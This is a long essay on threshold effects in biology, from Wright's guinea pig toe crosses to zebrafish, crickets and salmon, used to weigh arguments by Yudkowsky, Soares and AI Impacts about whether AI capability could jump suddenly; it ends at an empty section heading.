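# Threshold effects in evolution and whether one missing component can produce a large jump in general intelligence

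## The claim that general intelligence has a critical threshold

A threshold effect occurs when moving one quantity slightly past a certain value causes a large change in another. Biologists have found such effects in many animals. Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) suspect that general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including new ones, also has a threshold. Their main evidence is a single comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species are closely related and have similar brains, yet only humans can do algebra or have walked on the Moon. If a few late changes to an ape brain produced that gap, a few late changes to a computer program might produce a comparable one. The "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from limited to transformative abilities, could then be short.

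The best-known version of the inference comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In December 2008, during a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95% of their DNA, "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a critical threshold. He pictured "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

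He did hold the view only lightly, and he raised several of the obvious objections himself. The human and chimpanzee lines split millions of years ago, which leaves time for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the difference might be the sum of a cascade of improvements with no final gear. On the other side, he noted that the gross anatomy of the two brains hasn't diverged much, and that human artefacts became far more sophisticated quite suddenly, some tens of thousands of years ago. He also conceded that in evolution the last piece "can't literally be" a missing gear, because a clockmaker designs the other parts of a clock to fit that gear, whereas no ape ever had a human mind that was complete except for one part.

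So anyone who thinks a final set of changes made the difference has to explain what those changes were. Yudkowsky offered two guesses. One was reflection, the brain's modelling or control of itself. The other was motivation. Some apes may have become more curious and applied the brainpower they already had in new directions. Which guess is right matters for AI because programmers can choose a system's goals from the start. If motivation was the missing piece, AI shouldn't show the same jump, and it should be more useful at early stages than the history of apes would suggest.

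Yudkowsky had described the cascade a week or so earlier, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. He guessed that modelling other apes led to better modelling of oneself, which supported recursion, which enabled language, which gave rise to politics, which rewarded outwitting one's rivals. Each improvement put another within reach, or as he put it, "We fell up the stairs". Evolution needn't have sped up for this to happen, and no single step was special, but from far enough away a run of quick steps looks like one jump.

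Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which they answer with "Probably". They start from nuclear fission, where a little more uranium turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away, although the individual neutrons haven't changed. They argue that humans likewise have no special engineering module that chimpanzees lack, and that the main difference in gross anatomy is that human brains are three or four times larger. Brain size grew gradually, but a giant gap in ability still emerged. They don't claim to know what crossed the threshold. It might have been communication, abstract concepts, or a mixture of many factors, each of which had to be good enough before the whole would work. They allow that a dozen different factors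 could turn out to be the missing piece for AI. They also say that the book's main thesis doesn't depend on this argument, since AI that improved slowly would still surpass people eventually. A threshold would, however, change how long people can safely wait before they react.

The two versions are not fully consistent. If the human brain is mostly a larger copy of an ape's, that suggests size explains much of the difference in intelligence. But Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is almost certainly in the algorithms. He reasoned that if scaling up an early hominid's brain fourfold had been enough, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection pressure. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on a personal wiki that collects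 his statements on the subject, finds them ambiguous in another way. Some passages imply a "secret sauce", a deep insight into how thinking works that is hard to find and arrives late, while others imply a missing gear proper, a small last piece that still produces a large jump.

A simple objection also comes from biology. The threshold effects that geneticists know best involve small changes, such as in the number of toes on a guinea pig, which Sewall Wright explained in the 1930s. It is no surprise that complex organisms have some small thresholds, and this doesn't show whether evolution also has enormous ones, let alone whether computer programs do. The objection seems right, but how much it shows depends on the kind of threshold at issue, and people in the debate use the word for at least four different things.

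### Four things that people call a threshold

The guinea pig's toes are an example of a trait that depends on a cut-off on a hidden scale. Most traits are polygenic, meaning that many genes influence them, each with a small effect. The sum of these effects and the non-genetic influences is a continuous quantity that geneticists call the liability, $L$. An animal shows the trait if and only if $L$ exceeds some cut-off $T$. If liability follows a bell curve and the population's average is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) below the cut-off, about 16% of animals have the trait. Raising the average to the cut-off increases the share to 50%, and raising it by the same amount again increases the share to 84%. A gradual rise in liability has then produced the trait in most of the population.

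The size of the visible change when liability crosses a cut-off depends on how different the two states are, not on the cut-off itself, and the body must already be able to grow both. An extra toe, for example, is a modest addition to a foot that already has toes. For general intelligence to work this way, apes would already need a developmental programme for a human-like mind that only a little more liability would trigger. The objection from biology therefore applies directly to this version.

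A feedback factor passing 1 works differently. If each event in a chain causes, on average, $k$ further events of the same kind, one starting event becomes $k^n$ events after $n$ rounds. The chain dies out if $k$ is below 1 and keeps growing until something else stops it if $k$ is above 1. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports ground in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated that $k$ would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. In the first self-sustaining run, $k$ was 1.0006. At that value, a thousand neutrons would become about 400,000 after 10,000 rounds. If $k$ were 0.9994, about a tenth of one percent lower, only two or three would remain.

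When $k$ crosses 1, however, the growth per round changes only from minus 0.06% to plus 0.06%, so the reactor's output starts to rise gradually, without a sudden jump. How quickly the growth becomes explosive depends on how far $k$ is above 1 and how long each round takes. Fermi's pile doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to run it for twenty-eight minutes and shut it down. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if $k$ had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

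In the AI version of the argument, $k$ is the return on reinvested thinking, or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The research group AI Impacts replies in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that positive feedback loops are common in the world but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate it. The existence of a loop is therefore weak evidence without some estimate of its speed. The analogy to a nuclear chain reaction is looser still for human evolution, because improvements to a brain differ from one another in ways that neutrons do not. Yudkowsky's staircase in some ways resembles a chain reaction with $k$ above 1, but nobody has measured its $k$.

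Parts that multiply come closest to the image of the last gear. Suppose that a system has $n$ parts with qualities $q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_n$, each between 0 and 1, and that its performance is their product:

$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

If performance is the product of six parts, each at 0.9, it is about 0.53. If one part drops to 0.1, performance falls to about 0.06, even though the other five are still at 0.9. Perfecting any of those five would then raise performance by only 11%, while bringing the weak part back up to 0.9 would multiply it by nine. Someone who saw only the overall performance would see it stay very low for a long time and then jump.

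One part can limit overall performance even if performance isn't an exact product of the parts. Yudkowsky gives an example in which every meal needs one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes 1 unit of effort, but the first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, so nine meals take 45 + 9 = 54 units. If buns took no effort, 54 units would still produce only nine meals, because ten hot dogs take 55. A brain with one part that scales badly would be limited in the same way, however much its other parts improved.

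AI Impacts discusses a version of this claim for machines. To replace a person at a job, a machine must be at least passable at every skill the job involves, so by the time its worst skill is passable, its others may be far above human level. A driverless car safe enough for the road might be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answers that people can often supply the missing skills in the meantime. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example, so navigation won't suddenly improve when cars start driving themselves. AI Impacts acknowledges that this isn't always possible, since a human driver can't use a computer's speed while still doing the steering.

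In the remaining sense, a "threshold" is a level of ability that the outside world requires for some result. A system can improve steadily and still produce a sudden change in results when it reaches that level. For example, if an island is 100 kilometres away, increasing a boat's range from 99 to 101 kilometres makes the island reachable. Competition can also set a threshold, since a species or machine that is slightly better than its rival at everything may take nearly all of what they were competing for. The wiki page mentioned above gives an example about AI research, in which a system with an IQ of 30 is useless to the researchers, but one with an IQ of 35 can suddenly automate some part of their work.

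AI Impacts argues that such thresholds shouldn't produce jumps in value for money. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, gunmakers stuck at 100 metres per second would try to reach that speed, even at up to nearly a hundred times the old cost. Buyers would then get a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed would jump but value for money wouldn't. AI Impacts adds that beating humans is not a single threshold, because people differ in skill and the comparison varies from task to task.

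*Missing gear for intelligence* considers whether the argument depends on the gunmakers knowing where the threshold is, and it seems to. People can't invest in advance to reach a threshold if nobody knows where it is, which Yudkowsky and Soares say is the situation with AI. The argument fails outright for evolution, because natural selection has no foresight and can't work toward a later benefit. A population of apes could drift up to the threshold and past it without anything having anticipated the benefits of crossing it.

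Yudkowsky considers two thresholds that the human lineage may have crossed. The first is communication good enough for knowledge to accumulate across generations. If that gain was all-or-nothing, much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees came from a one-time improvement that smarter machines shouldn't be expected to repeat. He replies that humans may be only 1% of the way past this threshold, since they can't copy skills directly from one head to another, but he concedes that the first 1% may have been worth more than the other 99%. The second is generality itself, the ability to think about anything thinkable. He finds this one much less convincing because many people never manage to understand linear algebra.

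### Why evolution cannot wait for a last gear

Yudkowsky's concession about the missing gear follows from the idea that the parts multiply, combined with some basic population genetics. Fitness is the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave, relative to others in its population. Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that raise fitness become more common, because their carriers leave more offspring. A variant spreads because of its current benefits in the bodies and surroundings where it occurs, and benefits it might bring later don't help it spread now.

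Now let one of the $n$ parts be absent, so that $q_n = 0$. The product is zero. Improve the first part as much as you like and the product is still zero, because the gain from a small improvement in $q_1$ is $q_2 \times q_3 \times \cdots \times q_n$ times that improvement, and the last factor is nothing. The same goes for every part except the missing one. Selection therefore has no grip on any of them, at least as far as this function is concerned. It is actually worse than that, since parts cost something to keep. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and selection will tend to trim tissue that burns energy and does nothing. (A polygenic sum behaves quite differently. There each gene adds its bit whatever the others are doing, so selection can work on all of them at once.)

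A complex adaptation is also unlikely to evolve when all its parts exist but few individuals have them. In another 2008 post, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky imagines an adaptation with six interdependent parts, each depending on a gene that 10% of the population carries. Only one individual in a million has all six genes. A carrier of one gene has a one in 100,000 chance of having the other five, so if the complete set raised fitness by 1%, each gene's average advantage would be one part in ten million. Yudkowsky notes that halving a mutation's advantage doubles the time it needs to spread through a population and halves its chance of spreading at all. If the advantage is cut a thousandfold, the adaptation in practice never evolves.

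He concluded that a gene has to be nearly universal before selection can strongly favor a second gene that depends on it. A reader commented on the post that this is too strong. If 20% of a population carries gene A, a gene B that needs A gets a fifth of its full advantage, which can be enough for selection to favor it, as long as B does no harm in individuals without A. I think this objection is correct for two genes, but it doesn't work for six rare ones.

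Something with many necessary parts could conceivably evolve by sheer luck. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether any simple changes would make these animals much better at accumulating culture. Someone replying to him raised the possibility that a single mutation made fifty necessary changes at once. They called this extraordinarily unlikely and assumed that simple changes must have existed, since humans did evolve.

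A better answer is that the other parts were already useful for something else. Selection built them for those other jobs, and the last part then combined them. This is the only way evolution could produce this kind of jump, and it requires most of the parts to predate the jump. The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr doubted that evolution in general often works this way. He was reviewing a book by the biochemist Michael Behe, who had argued that cells contain machinery too interdependent to have evolved. In the review, *Darwin v. Intelligent Design (Again)*, Orr suggested that parts that evolved for one purpose would very rarely move wholesale to another, and compared this to half of a car's transmission suddenly helping out with the airbag.

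A late combination of old parts may be more plausible for brains than for blood-clotting proteins. Memory, vision and the ability to keep track of companions are useful even to an animal that will never do mathematics. Parts that learn are also easier to reuse than parts with one fixed job. Yudkowsky's example is people playing chess with visual systems that evolved to pick out tigers on the savanna. This makes such a combination believable, but it doesn't show that one occurred.

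Orr instead adopted a solution from the geneticist H. J. Muller, who hinted at it in 1918 and worked it out in 1939. A part can start as a mere improvement and become essential later. Suppose part A does some job with a performance of 1, and adding part B raises that to 1.2. Then A changes into a form that performs at 1.5, but only works when B is present. Each step is a small gain, but removing B now drops performance from 1.5 to zero. Orr's example is lungs, which began as a convenience that let some animals exploit dry land. Once those animals' descendants had evolved limbs for walking, lungs were "no longer luxuries". *The Mullerian Two-Step, or Why Behe's "Irreducible Complexity" is silly*, a post on a forum about science and religion, adds Muller's own point that not every step has to be an improvement, because harmless changes can also make a part essential.

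This matters for arguments about human intelligence that judge a component's importance by what happens when it is missing. Yudkowsky once made such an argument about feral children, who grow up without language or human company. He remarked that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. That is true, but by Muller's logic the size of the loss shows how much the rest of the mind has come to depend on the part, not how much the part added when it first appeared or whether it came last.

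An apparent jump in general intelligence could also occur without any missing component. Suppose that performance is the product of several factors, all present in some crude form. A 10% improvement in any factor then raises the product by 10%, so selection can work on whichever is easiest to change. (Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, that evolution wasn't selecting for human-like abilities until late, would then explain why the increase started when it did.) For example, if an ape had half of a human's quality on each of six abilities, it would perform one sixty-fourth as well as a human on a task where performance is the product of all six. An observer might conclude that the ape lacked some vital ingredient, even though it had all six abilities. An intermediate species with three quarters of the human level on each ability would score about 18%, but if all such species had died out, the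 observer would see only the large gap between apes and humans.

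## Guinea pig toes: a difference that looked like one gene

Guinea pigs normally have four toes on each front foot and three on each hind foot. In June 1901, a pair belonging to the Harvard geneticist William Castle produced a male with an extra toe on its left hind foot. It wasn't much of a toe. It had a claw and apparently some bone, but no proper muscles or tendons, and it hung limply from the side of the foot until the animal lost it. Castle, in *The Origin of a Polydactylous Race of Guinea-Pigs*, published in 1906, wrote that he had never seen or heard of a fourth hind toe in the species before. He decided to breed from this male. ("Polydactylous" means having extra digits.)

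Fifteen of the male's 77 young had an extra toe, compared with 48 of 86 for one of his sons and 82 of 83 for a great-grandson. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the later males also tended to have mates with better extra toes. But Castle also compared the young that the father and son had with similar females, using a scale on which 100 means that all the young had a well-formed extra toe on both hind feet. With mothers whose own extra toes were poor, the father's young scored 19 and the son's scored 57.5. The extra toes also became better formed, and many of the later animals could walk on them.

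Castle couldn't explain the extra toe with the genetics of his day. Gregor Mendel's rules predicted separate classes of offspring in simple ratios, while the older idea of blending predicted that offspring would fall between their parents. Castle's crosses produced a mix of normal feet, limp flaps and well-formed toes, in proportions that varied with the father. He concluded that the trait's inheritance was somewhere between Mendelian and blending, and guessed that the same was true of most traits.

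The four-toed stock then passed to his student Sewall Wright. Nautilus' *Evolution and Guinea Pig Toes* (2025) recounts how Wright left Harvard in 1915 for a government research station, where breeders had been mating guinea pig brothers with their sisters for generations to study inbreeding. Such inbreeding makes members of a strain nearly identical genetically, so it is easier to study how two strains differ. In 1934 Wright published the results of crossing the four-toed strain, by then known as strain D, with an inbred three-toed strain called strain 2.

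### The crosses and the breeding tests

All 146 of the first-generation young had three toes on each hind foot. When Wright mated these animals with one another, 19.3% of the second generation had four. When he mated first-generation animals with strain D (a backcross), 44.6% of the young had three toes and the rest had four.

This pattern looks like Mendelian inheritance of a single gene with a three-toed version, *A*, and a four-toed version, *a*, where one copy of *A* is enough to give an animal three toes. Strain 2 would be *AA* and strain D would be *aa*. The first generation would all be *Aa* and have three toes. A quarter of the second generation would be *aa* and have four. In the backcross, half of the young would be *Aa*, with three toes, and half *aa*, with four. The observed 19.3% and 44.6% are a little below the predicted 25% and 50%, but close enough that the single-gene explanation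 can't be ruled out at first glance.

Wright then mated females from the backcross to strain D. If one gene were responsible, the three-toed females would all be *Aa*, and 50% of their young would be three-toed. The four-toed females would all be *aa* and would have no three-toed young. The actual proportions were almost the same, at 22.6% for the three-toed females and 16.0% for the four-toed females.

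If the two kinds of mother are as common as they were in the backcross, about 19% of all their young have three toes, close to the roughly 22% expected from a single gene. Someone who counted the young without recording each mother's toes would have found another result that looked like the effect of one gene.

Wright concluded that the strains differed in at least three genetic factors, and more probably four. Fraser (1976), in *The Multifactorial/Threshold Concept*, concluded more generally that results from a second generation and a first backcross can look like the effect of a single gene, so proof requires breeding from their offspring. A single gene is sometimes responsible. Wright (1935), in *A Mutation of the Guinea Pig, Tending to Restore the Pentadactyl Foot*, described a mutation that tends to restore the five-toed foot.

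### A hidden scale with two cut-offs

Wright proposed that the genes add to a hidden liability instead of setting the number of toes directly. His scale has two cut-offs, at 0 and 1. Animals below 0 have three toes, those between 0 and 1 have an imperfect fourth toe, and those above 1 have a good fourth toe.

With only one cut-off, the percentages can show how many standard deviations the average is from it, but not how wide the spread is, because nothing fixes the units. Felsenstein, in *Using the quantitative genetic threshold model for inferences between and within species* (2005), handles this by setting the spread to 1. Wright instead used the distance between his two cut-offs as the unit, so populations could differ in spread.

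If liability follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of animals with some kind of fourth toe is

$$P(L > 0) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0 - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. For the first generation, Wright's figures were a mean of −2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The cut-off is then 2.0/0.8 = 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and only 0.6% of animals should exceed it. That is about one animal in 146, and Wright found none. For the second generation his figures were −1.74 and 2.0. The cut-off is now only 0.87 standard deviations above the mean, and 19.2% of animals should exceed it.

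The mean hardly moved between the two generations, so nearly all of the new four-toed animals come from the wider spread. If the standard deviation had stayed at 0.8, only about 1.5% of the second generation would have had a fourth toe. First-generation animals are all genetically alike because each inherits one set of genes from each strain. The spread widens in the second generation because their young inherit different mixtures of the two sets. A few of these mixtures contain enough of strain D's genes to put an animal over the cut-off.

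Wright fitted the means and standard deviations to the percentages, so the match between 19.2% and 19.3% is not evidence for any of this. The first generation's percentage doesn't determine both its mean and its standard deviation, since a mean of −2.5 with a standard deviation of 1 would also put 0.6% of animals above the cut-off. The breeding tests provide the independent check.

To see how several genes can pass for one, and then fail those tests, it helps to work through a simple case. Suppose that the strains differ in three genes with equal effects, and that each copy from strain 2 lowers liability by 1.5. Let strain D, with no such copies, have an average liability of 2.5. The first generation has three copies and averages −2.0, as in Wright's fit, while strain 2 has six and averages −6.5. Non-genetic variation adds a standard deviation of 0.8 to each group. (The second generation's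 standard deviation then comes out at 2.0, which also matches.)

Backcross animals have zero, one, two or three copies from strain 2, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Their average liabilities are 2.5, 1.0, −0.5 and −2.0. The cut-off at 0 falls between the averages for one copy and two, so it divides the animals roughly in half, as a single gene would. But animals in the same half can carry different numbers of copies. A typical three-toed animal has two copies from strain 2 and passes on only one of them on average, which usually isn't enough to keep its young below the cut-off. Many four-toed animals carry one or two copies, so some of their young have three toes.

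| Cross | One gene | Three equal genes with a cut-off | Wright's animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: four-toed | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Second generation: four-toed | 25% | 16% | 19.3% |
| Backcross to D: three-toed | 50% | 44% | 44.6% |
| Three-toed backcross females × D: three-toed | 50% | 28% | 22.6% |
| Four-toed backcross females × D: three-toed | 0% | 7% | 16.0% |

The three-gene figures are an illustration in round numbers, not Wright's own calculation. They fit the first three rows about as well as the one-gene figures do, and the last two much better. They still overstate how much the mother's toes mattered. Assuming more non-genetic variation would reduce this error, because a mother's toes would then be a poorer guide to her genes.

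Two populations can differ sharply in a visible trait because of several genes, even when their first two generations of hybrids fit the pattern expected from one gene. In guinea pigs, a third round of breeding showed that several genes were involved. Nobody can do the same with humans and chimpanzees, so we can infer very little from the sharpness of the difference between them about how many changes produced it.

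### Why genetically identical animals can differ

Wright also studied strain 35, another inbred strain, in which some animals had three toes and others had four. The animals were genetically alike, so genes couldn't explain the difference. In the liability model, the strain's average liability is close enough to the cut-off that small non-genetic differences put some animals above it.

Jenkins (2024), in *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance*, notes that Wright considered causes such as an animal's position in the womb and its blood supply before birth. Wright also allowed for "the intangible sort of causes to which the word chance is applied". Molecular biologists have since found much random variation inside cells. A cell has only two copies of most genes and makes their products in irregular bursts, so even genetically identical cells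 in the same surroundings end up with different amounts of these products.

Castle's records contain an even closer comparison, although he didn't use it this way. A guinea pig's two hind feet have the same genes and the same mother, and develop at the same time. Yet the founding male had an extra toe on only one foot, and so did some of his descendants. Across the whole stock, Castle counted 630 extra toes on left feet and 589 on right feet. He tried twice to increase this imbalance by selection and failed.

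Liability may be just a name for whatever would produce the observed percentages. Jenkins calls it "an intangible construct that cannot be measured", and argues that biologists should look for something measurable to replace it. They have succeeded in some simple cases. For example, researchers measured the activity of the enzymes that control division in hundreds of individual fission yeast cells. No cells divided below a certain level of activity, and the share that divided rose steeply above it.

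Cleft palate is a more complicated case, and its cut-off has a fairly clear physical meaning. The roof of the mouth forms from two shelves of tissue that start out vertical, one on each side of the tongue. They have to swing up above the tongue, grow toward each other and fuse. Meanwhile the head is getting wider, so if the shelves swing up too late, they cannot meet and the palate stays open. Fraser therefore treats the time at which the shelves become horizontal as the continuous variable, and the last moment at which they can still meet as the cut-off. He and his colleagues found that cortisone delays the shelves in embryos, and that the same dose causes fewer clefts in strains whose shelves normally move early. Many genes and outside influences can affect the timing, and a small difference in timing can determine whether the palate closes.

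Medical geneticists use the same model for human diseases that run in families without following Mendel's ratios. Pyloric stenosis, a blockage of the stomach's outlet in infants, affects about five times as many boys as girls. Yet Fraser reports that the relatives of affected girls are at greater risk than the relatives of affected boys, with a risk of 18% for the brother of an affected girl and 2.5% for the sister of an affected boy. This makes sense if girls are on average further below the cut-off. A girl who still has the disease probably has an unusually high genetic liability, and she shares much of it with her brother.

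Fraser adds that a single major gene, combined with variation in the environment, could produce the same family patterns. Doctors usually see only the people beyond the cut-off, and the tail of a distribution is a poor guide to the shape of the rest. So the liability model explains how an all-or-nothing disease can arise from many small causes, but a disease can fit the model without having them.

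Geneticists can now measure part of the liability from DNA. They add up the small effects of many common variants into a polygenic score, then check whether the score changes the risk for people who also carry a rare, harmful variant. Heyne, Ludwig and Schmidt (2026), in *Polygenic scores as modifiers in Mendelian diseases*, report that Finnish carriers of a harmful variant in the gene *CHEK2* have a lifetime breast cancer risk of 9% if their polygenic score is in the lowest tenth, 29% if it is in the middle four-fifths, and 59% if it is in the highest tenth. On the liability scale, the two increases are nearly equal, at about 0.8 standard deviations each, as expected if the score simply adds to the other influences on liability. Carriers of a harmful variant in another gene, *PALB2*, fit this pattern less well. Their risks are 49%, 55% and 84%, so almost all of the increase is between the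 middle group and the highest tenth.

### Moving a population across the cut-off

If the model is right, breeders should be able to push a population far to either side of a cut-off by selecting only on the visible trait. Castle had more or less done this with toes, without having the model. Sucharov, Ray and colleagues (2019), in *Selective breeding modifies mef2ca mutant incomplete penetrance*, did it in both directions with zebrafish and could also examine the genes.

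Their fish had a mutation that disables *mef2ca*, a gene that helps shape the face. Some fish with two disabled copies grow extra bone near the gill cover. The model estimates that about 32% of them did in the starting population. In each generation, the researchers mated brothers and sisters that each had one disabled copy, then counted how many of the young with two disabled copies had the extra bone. They bred one strain from families with low counts and another from families with high counts. All the fish they counted had the same *mef2ca* mutation, so any lasting change had to come from somewhere else in the genome.

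The share with extra bone was below 1% in the low strain after seven generations and above 90% in the high strain after eight. Sucharov and colleagues estimated that the average liabilities of the two strains differed by 2.6 standard deviations, though the most extreme percentages imply a difference of at least 3.6. Yet fish with two working copies of *mef2ca* looked normal in both strains. The accumulated differences had no visible effect on the skeleton until the mutation brought the fish close to the cut-off.

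The researchers selected only for the extra bone, but many other defects changed along with it. In more than ten years of keeping these mutants, the laboratory had never raised a fish with two disabled copies to adulthood. In the low strain, some of these fish now grew into fertile adults that looked just like their normal siblings. In the high strain, some fish with only one disabled copy had defects, although one working copy had previously been enough to prevent them.

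In the high strain, fish with one disabled copy had two defects, a shortened cartilage and fused jaw joints. These were also among the hardest defects to get rid of in the low strain. This pattern is harder to explain without a hidden scale. One liability with several cut-offs would explain it, because a defect with a low cut-off should appear first when liability rises and disappear last when it falls.

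Part of the liability came from a signalling pathway called Notch, which works against *mef2ca* in the developing face. The mutation increased the activity of *her6*, a gene that Notch controls, in the high strain but not in the low strain. Injecting *her6* RNA into unselected mutants raised the share with extra bone from 18% to 41%. A low dose of a drug that blocks Notch made several defects less common in the high strain without visibly harming normal fish.

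A single scale is still a simplification. Disabling one of the Notch genes didn't prevent fused jaw joints, although selective breeding did make them less common, so other pathways must be involved. After crossing a low-strain fish with an unselected one, the researchers quickly bred a new high strain, and they inferred that relatively few genes were responsible.

As with Muller's essential parts, how much harm a loss did depended on the rest of the animal. The same broken gene killed most zebrafish, but a strain that differed from them by a few generations of breeding could survive it.

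### How large a step can a threshold produce?

A species can cross a cut-off without any generation differing much from the one before. Felsenstein points out that a population will show only one state when its average liability is far from the cut-off, and both when the average is near it. *Unlocking a flexible set of phylogenetic models* (Revell, Alencar and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole evolutionary trees. Liability changes continuously along each branch, and the visible trait changes whenever liability crosses a cut-off. A biologist who compares only the living species at the tips sees two separate states and not the continuous change that produced them.

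The mixed period can last hundreds of generations. For the share of animals with the new state to rise from 1% to 99%, the average has to move by about 4.7 standard deviations. At a hundredth of a standard deviation per generation, that takes about 465 generations. Strong selective breeding can produce most of the shift in fewer than ten, as it did in the guinea pigs and zebrafish. At either speed, parents with one state will for a time have young with the other, and both states will be common in the same families. Felsenstein adds that a lineage that has just crossed the threshold is quite likely to cross back.

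If a human-like mind were a threshold trait in this sense, the first individuals to have one would have grown up among close relatives who didn't. Such minds would have gone from rare to common as the population's average liability rose smoothly, so the population would have changed gradually even though individuals differed sharply.

The size of that individual jump is a separate question, and in guinea pigs it was small. The species still has a little toe on its front feet, and its ancestors had one on the hind feet too. The extra toe grows in exactly the position of the lost one, and when it is well formed it has the right nerves and muscles. Castle thought it at least as hard to believe that all this had arisen from nothing as that the ability to make the toe had lain dormant. Either way, most of what a guinea pig needs to make the toe was there long before June 1901. The toe also came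 in every grade from a flap of skin to a working digit, so the jump from three toes to four is partly a result of counting in whole numbers.

The threshold model's equations don't include the size of the difference between the two states, so the model would work just as well for a wing or a second head, provided that development could already produce one. The small size of an extra toe is therefore weak evidence that thresholds in biology produce only small changes. Some insects grow up with or without a full set of working wings, depending on which side of a threshold they fall.

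## Winged insects, salmon and axolotls: large switches between existing forms

The sand cricket *Gryllus firmus* has two main adult forms. Long-winged crickets have full hindwings and large flight muscles, and can fly to a new home. Short-winged crickets have stunted hindwings and weak muscles and can't fly, but the females lay more eggs early in adult life. The forms also differ in hormone levels, energy use and behaviour, according to *Dissecting cricket genomes for the advancement of entomology and entomophagy*. Which form a cricket takes depends on a cut-off, as a guinea pig's fourth toe does, so threshold traits can involve large differences.

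The evolutionary biologist Derek Roff treated this cricket's wing form as a threshold trait whose hidden liability depends on many genes and on the insect's surroundings. The leading candidate for that liability is juvenile hormone, which holds back adult development. On this account, a cricket develops short wings if its hormone level stays too high during a sensitive period late in its growth.

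Biologists usually locate the cut-off by counting the crickets on each side of it. In the 1990s researchers bred one line for long wings and another for short wings. *Selection on dispersal drives evolution of metabolic capacities for energy production* reports that about 95% of each line still develops the wings it was bred for. If the underlying trait follows an equally wide bell curve in both lines, their averages lie about 1.6 standard deviations on either side of the cut-off. The total difference, about 3.3 standard deviations, is similar to that between the selected zebrafish strains.

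Crowding can also push a cricket across the cut-off. Zhao and Zhu (2014), in *Effects of environmental factors and appendage injury on the wing variation*, reared another species, *Velarifictorus ornatus*, at different densities. At 25°C, 11.2% of young crickets kept alone grew long wings. The proportion was higher with two to a container, but lower with five or ten. The cue is therefore distinct from the liability, since more crowding first raises the chance of long wings and then lowers it.

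The two forms of sand cricket also differ somewhat in their genetics. In *Are we underestimating the genetic variances of dimorphic traits?*, Roff and Daphne Fairbairn measured five traits in both forms and both sexes. For some traits, the genetic correlation between the groups was significantly below 1, which means genes that increase a trait in one group don't increase it equally in the other. Where that is true of the wing forms, selection can improve the flier and the egg-layer partly independently.

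### Salmon that mature before going to sea

Atlantic salmon hatch in rivers and spend one to seven years there before migrating to the sea. They feed at sea for another one to five years, roughly doubling in size with each extra year, and then return to breed. But some males mature in the river without going to sea. These "mature parr" can weigh a hundred or even a thousand times less than a returning male. They sneak into nests and fertilise some of the eggs. Lepais, Manicki and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic architecture of threshold reaction norms for male alternative reproductive tactics*, note that each one fathers far fewer offspring than a large male, but together they have accounted for 25% to 87% of male reproduction in one French river.

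The cue is early growth. In the model that Lepais and colleagues used, a male matures early if his growth $x$ exceeds a cut-off $T$, and males inherit different cut-offs. This is the guinea pig model with the liability split in two:

$$L = x - T, \qquad \text{early maturation if } L > 0$$

A gene can therefore make early maturation more likely either by speeding up growth or by lowering the cut-off. To tell these apart, the researchers crossed each of two females with one male that had matured early and one that had gone to sea. They released 1,200 of the young into a semi-natural stream, weighed the survivors in spring and checked in the autumn which males had matured.

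About 85% of the sons of early-maturing fathers had matured, against 29% of the sons of sea-going fathers. Differences in growth explained little of this gap, so most of it came from differences in the cut-off. Fish in the downstream half of the channel were about a gram heavier in spring than those upstream. More of them matured in most of the families, but their estimated cut-offs were much the same. Genetic differences accounted for an estimated 90% of the variation, with a plausible range of 67% to 100%. That estimate comes from only four families, chosen for their contrasting fathers, so it may not apply to wild salmon generally.

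One region of chromosome 25 explained 20.6% of the variation in the cut-off. It includes *vgll3*, a gene involved in fat storage, although the strongest signal was just beside the gene. *Beyond large-effect loci* notes that *vgll3* also accounts for 39% of the variation in how long wild European salmon stay at sea. Many other genes have smaller effects, so Reid (2022), in *Intrinsic emergence and modulation of sex‐specific dominance reversals in threshold traits*, treats salmon maturation as a threshold trait with one large-effect gene on a polygenic background.

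The effect of *vgll3* can look larger than it is. *Cis-regulatory differences in isoform expression associate with life history strategy variation* reports an experiment in which 20% of males with two "early" copies of the gene matured in their first year, compared with 2% of those with two "late" copies. This tenfold difference requires a shift in liability of only about 1.2 standard deviations, because both groups were well below the cut-off on average. If the cut-off had been midway between their averages, the same shift would have raised the share from 27% to 73%, less than a threefold increase. *Atlantic salmon (Salmo salar) age at maturity is strongly affected by temperature* reports that one early copy had 39% of the effect of warming the water by 1.8°C, so the warming had a larger effect than two copies.

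### Axolotls and thyroid hormone

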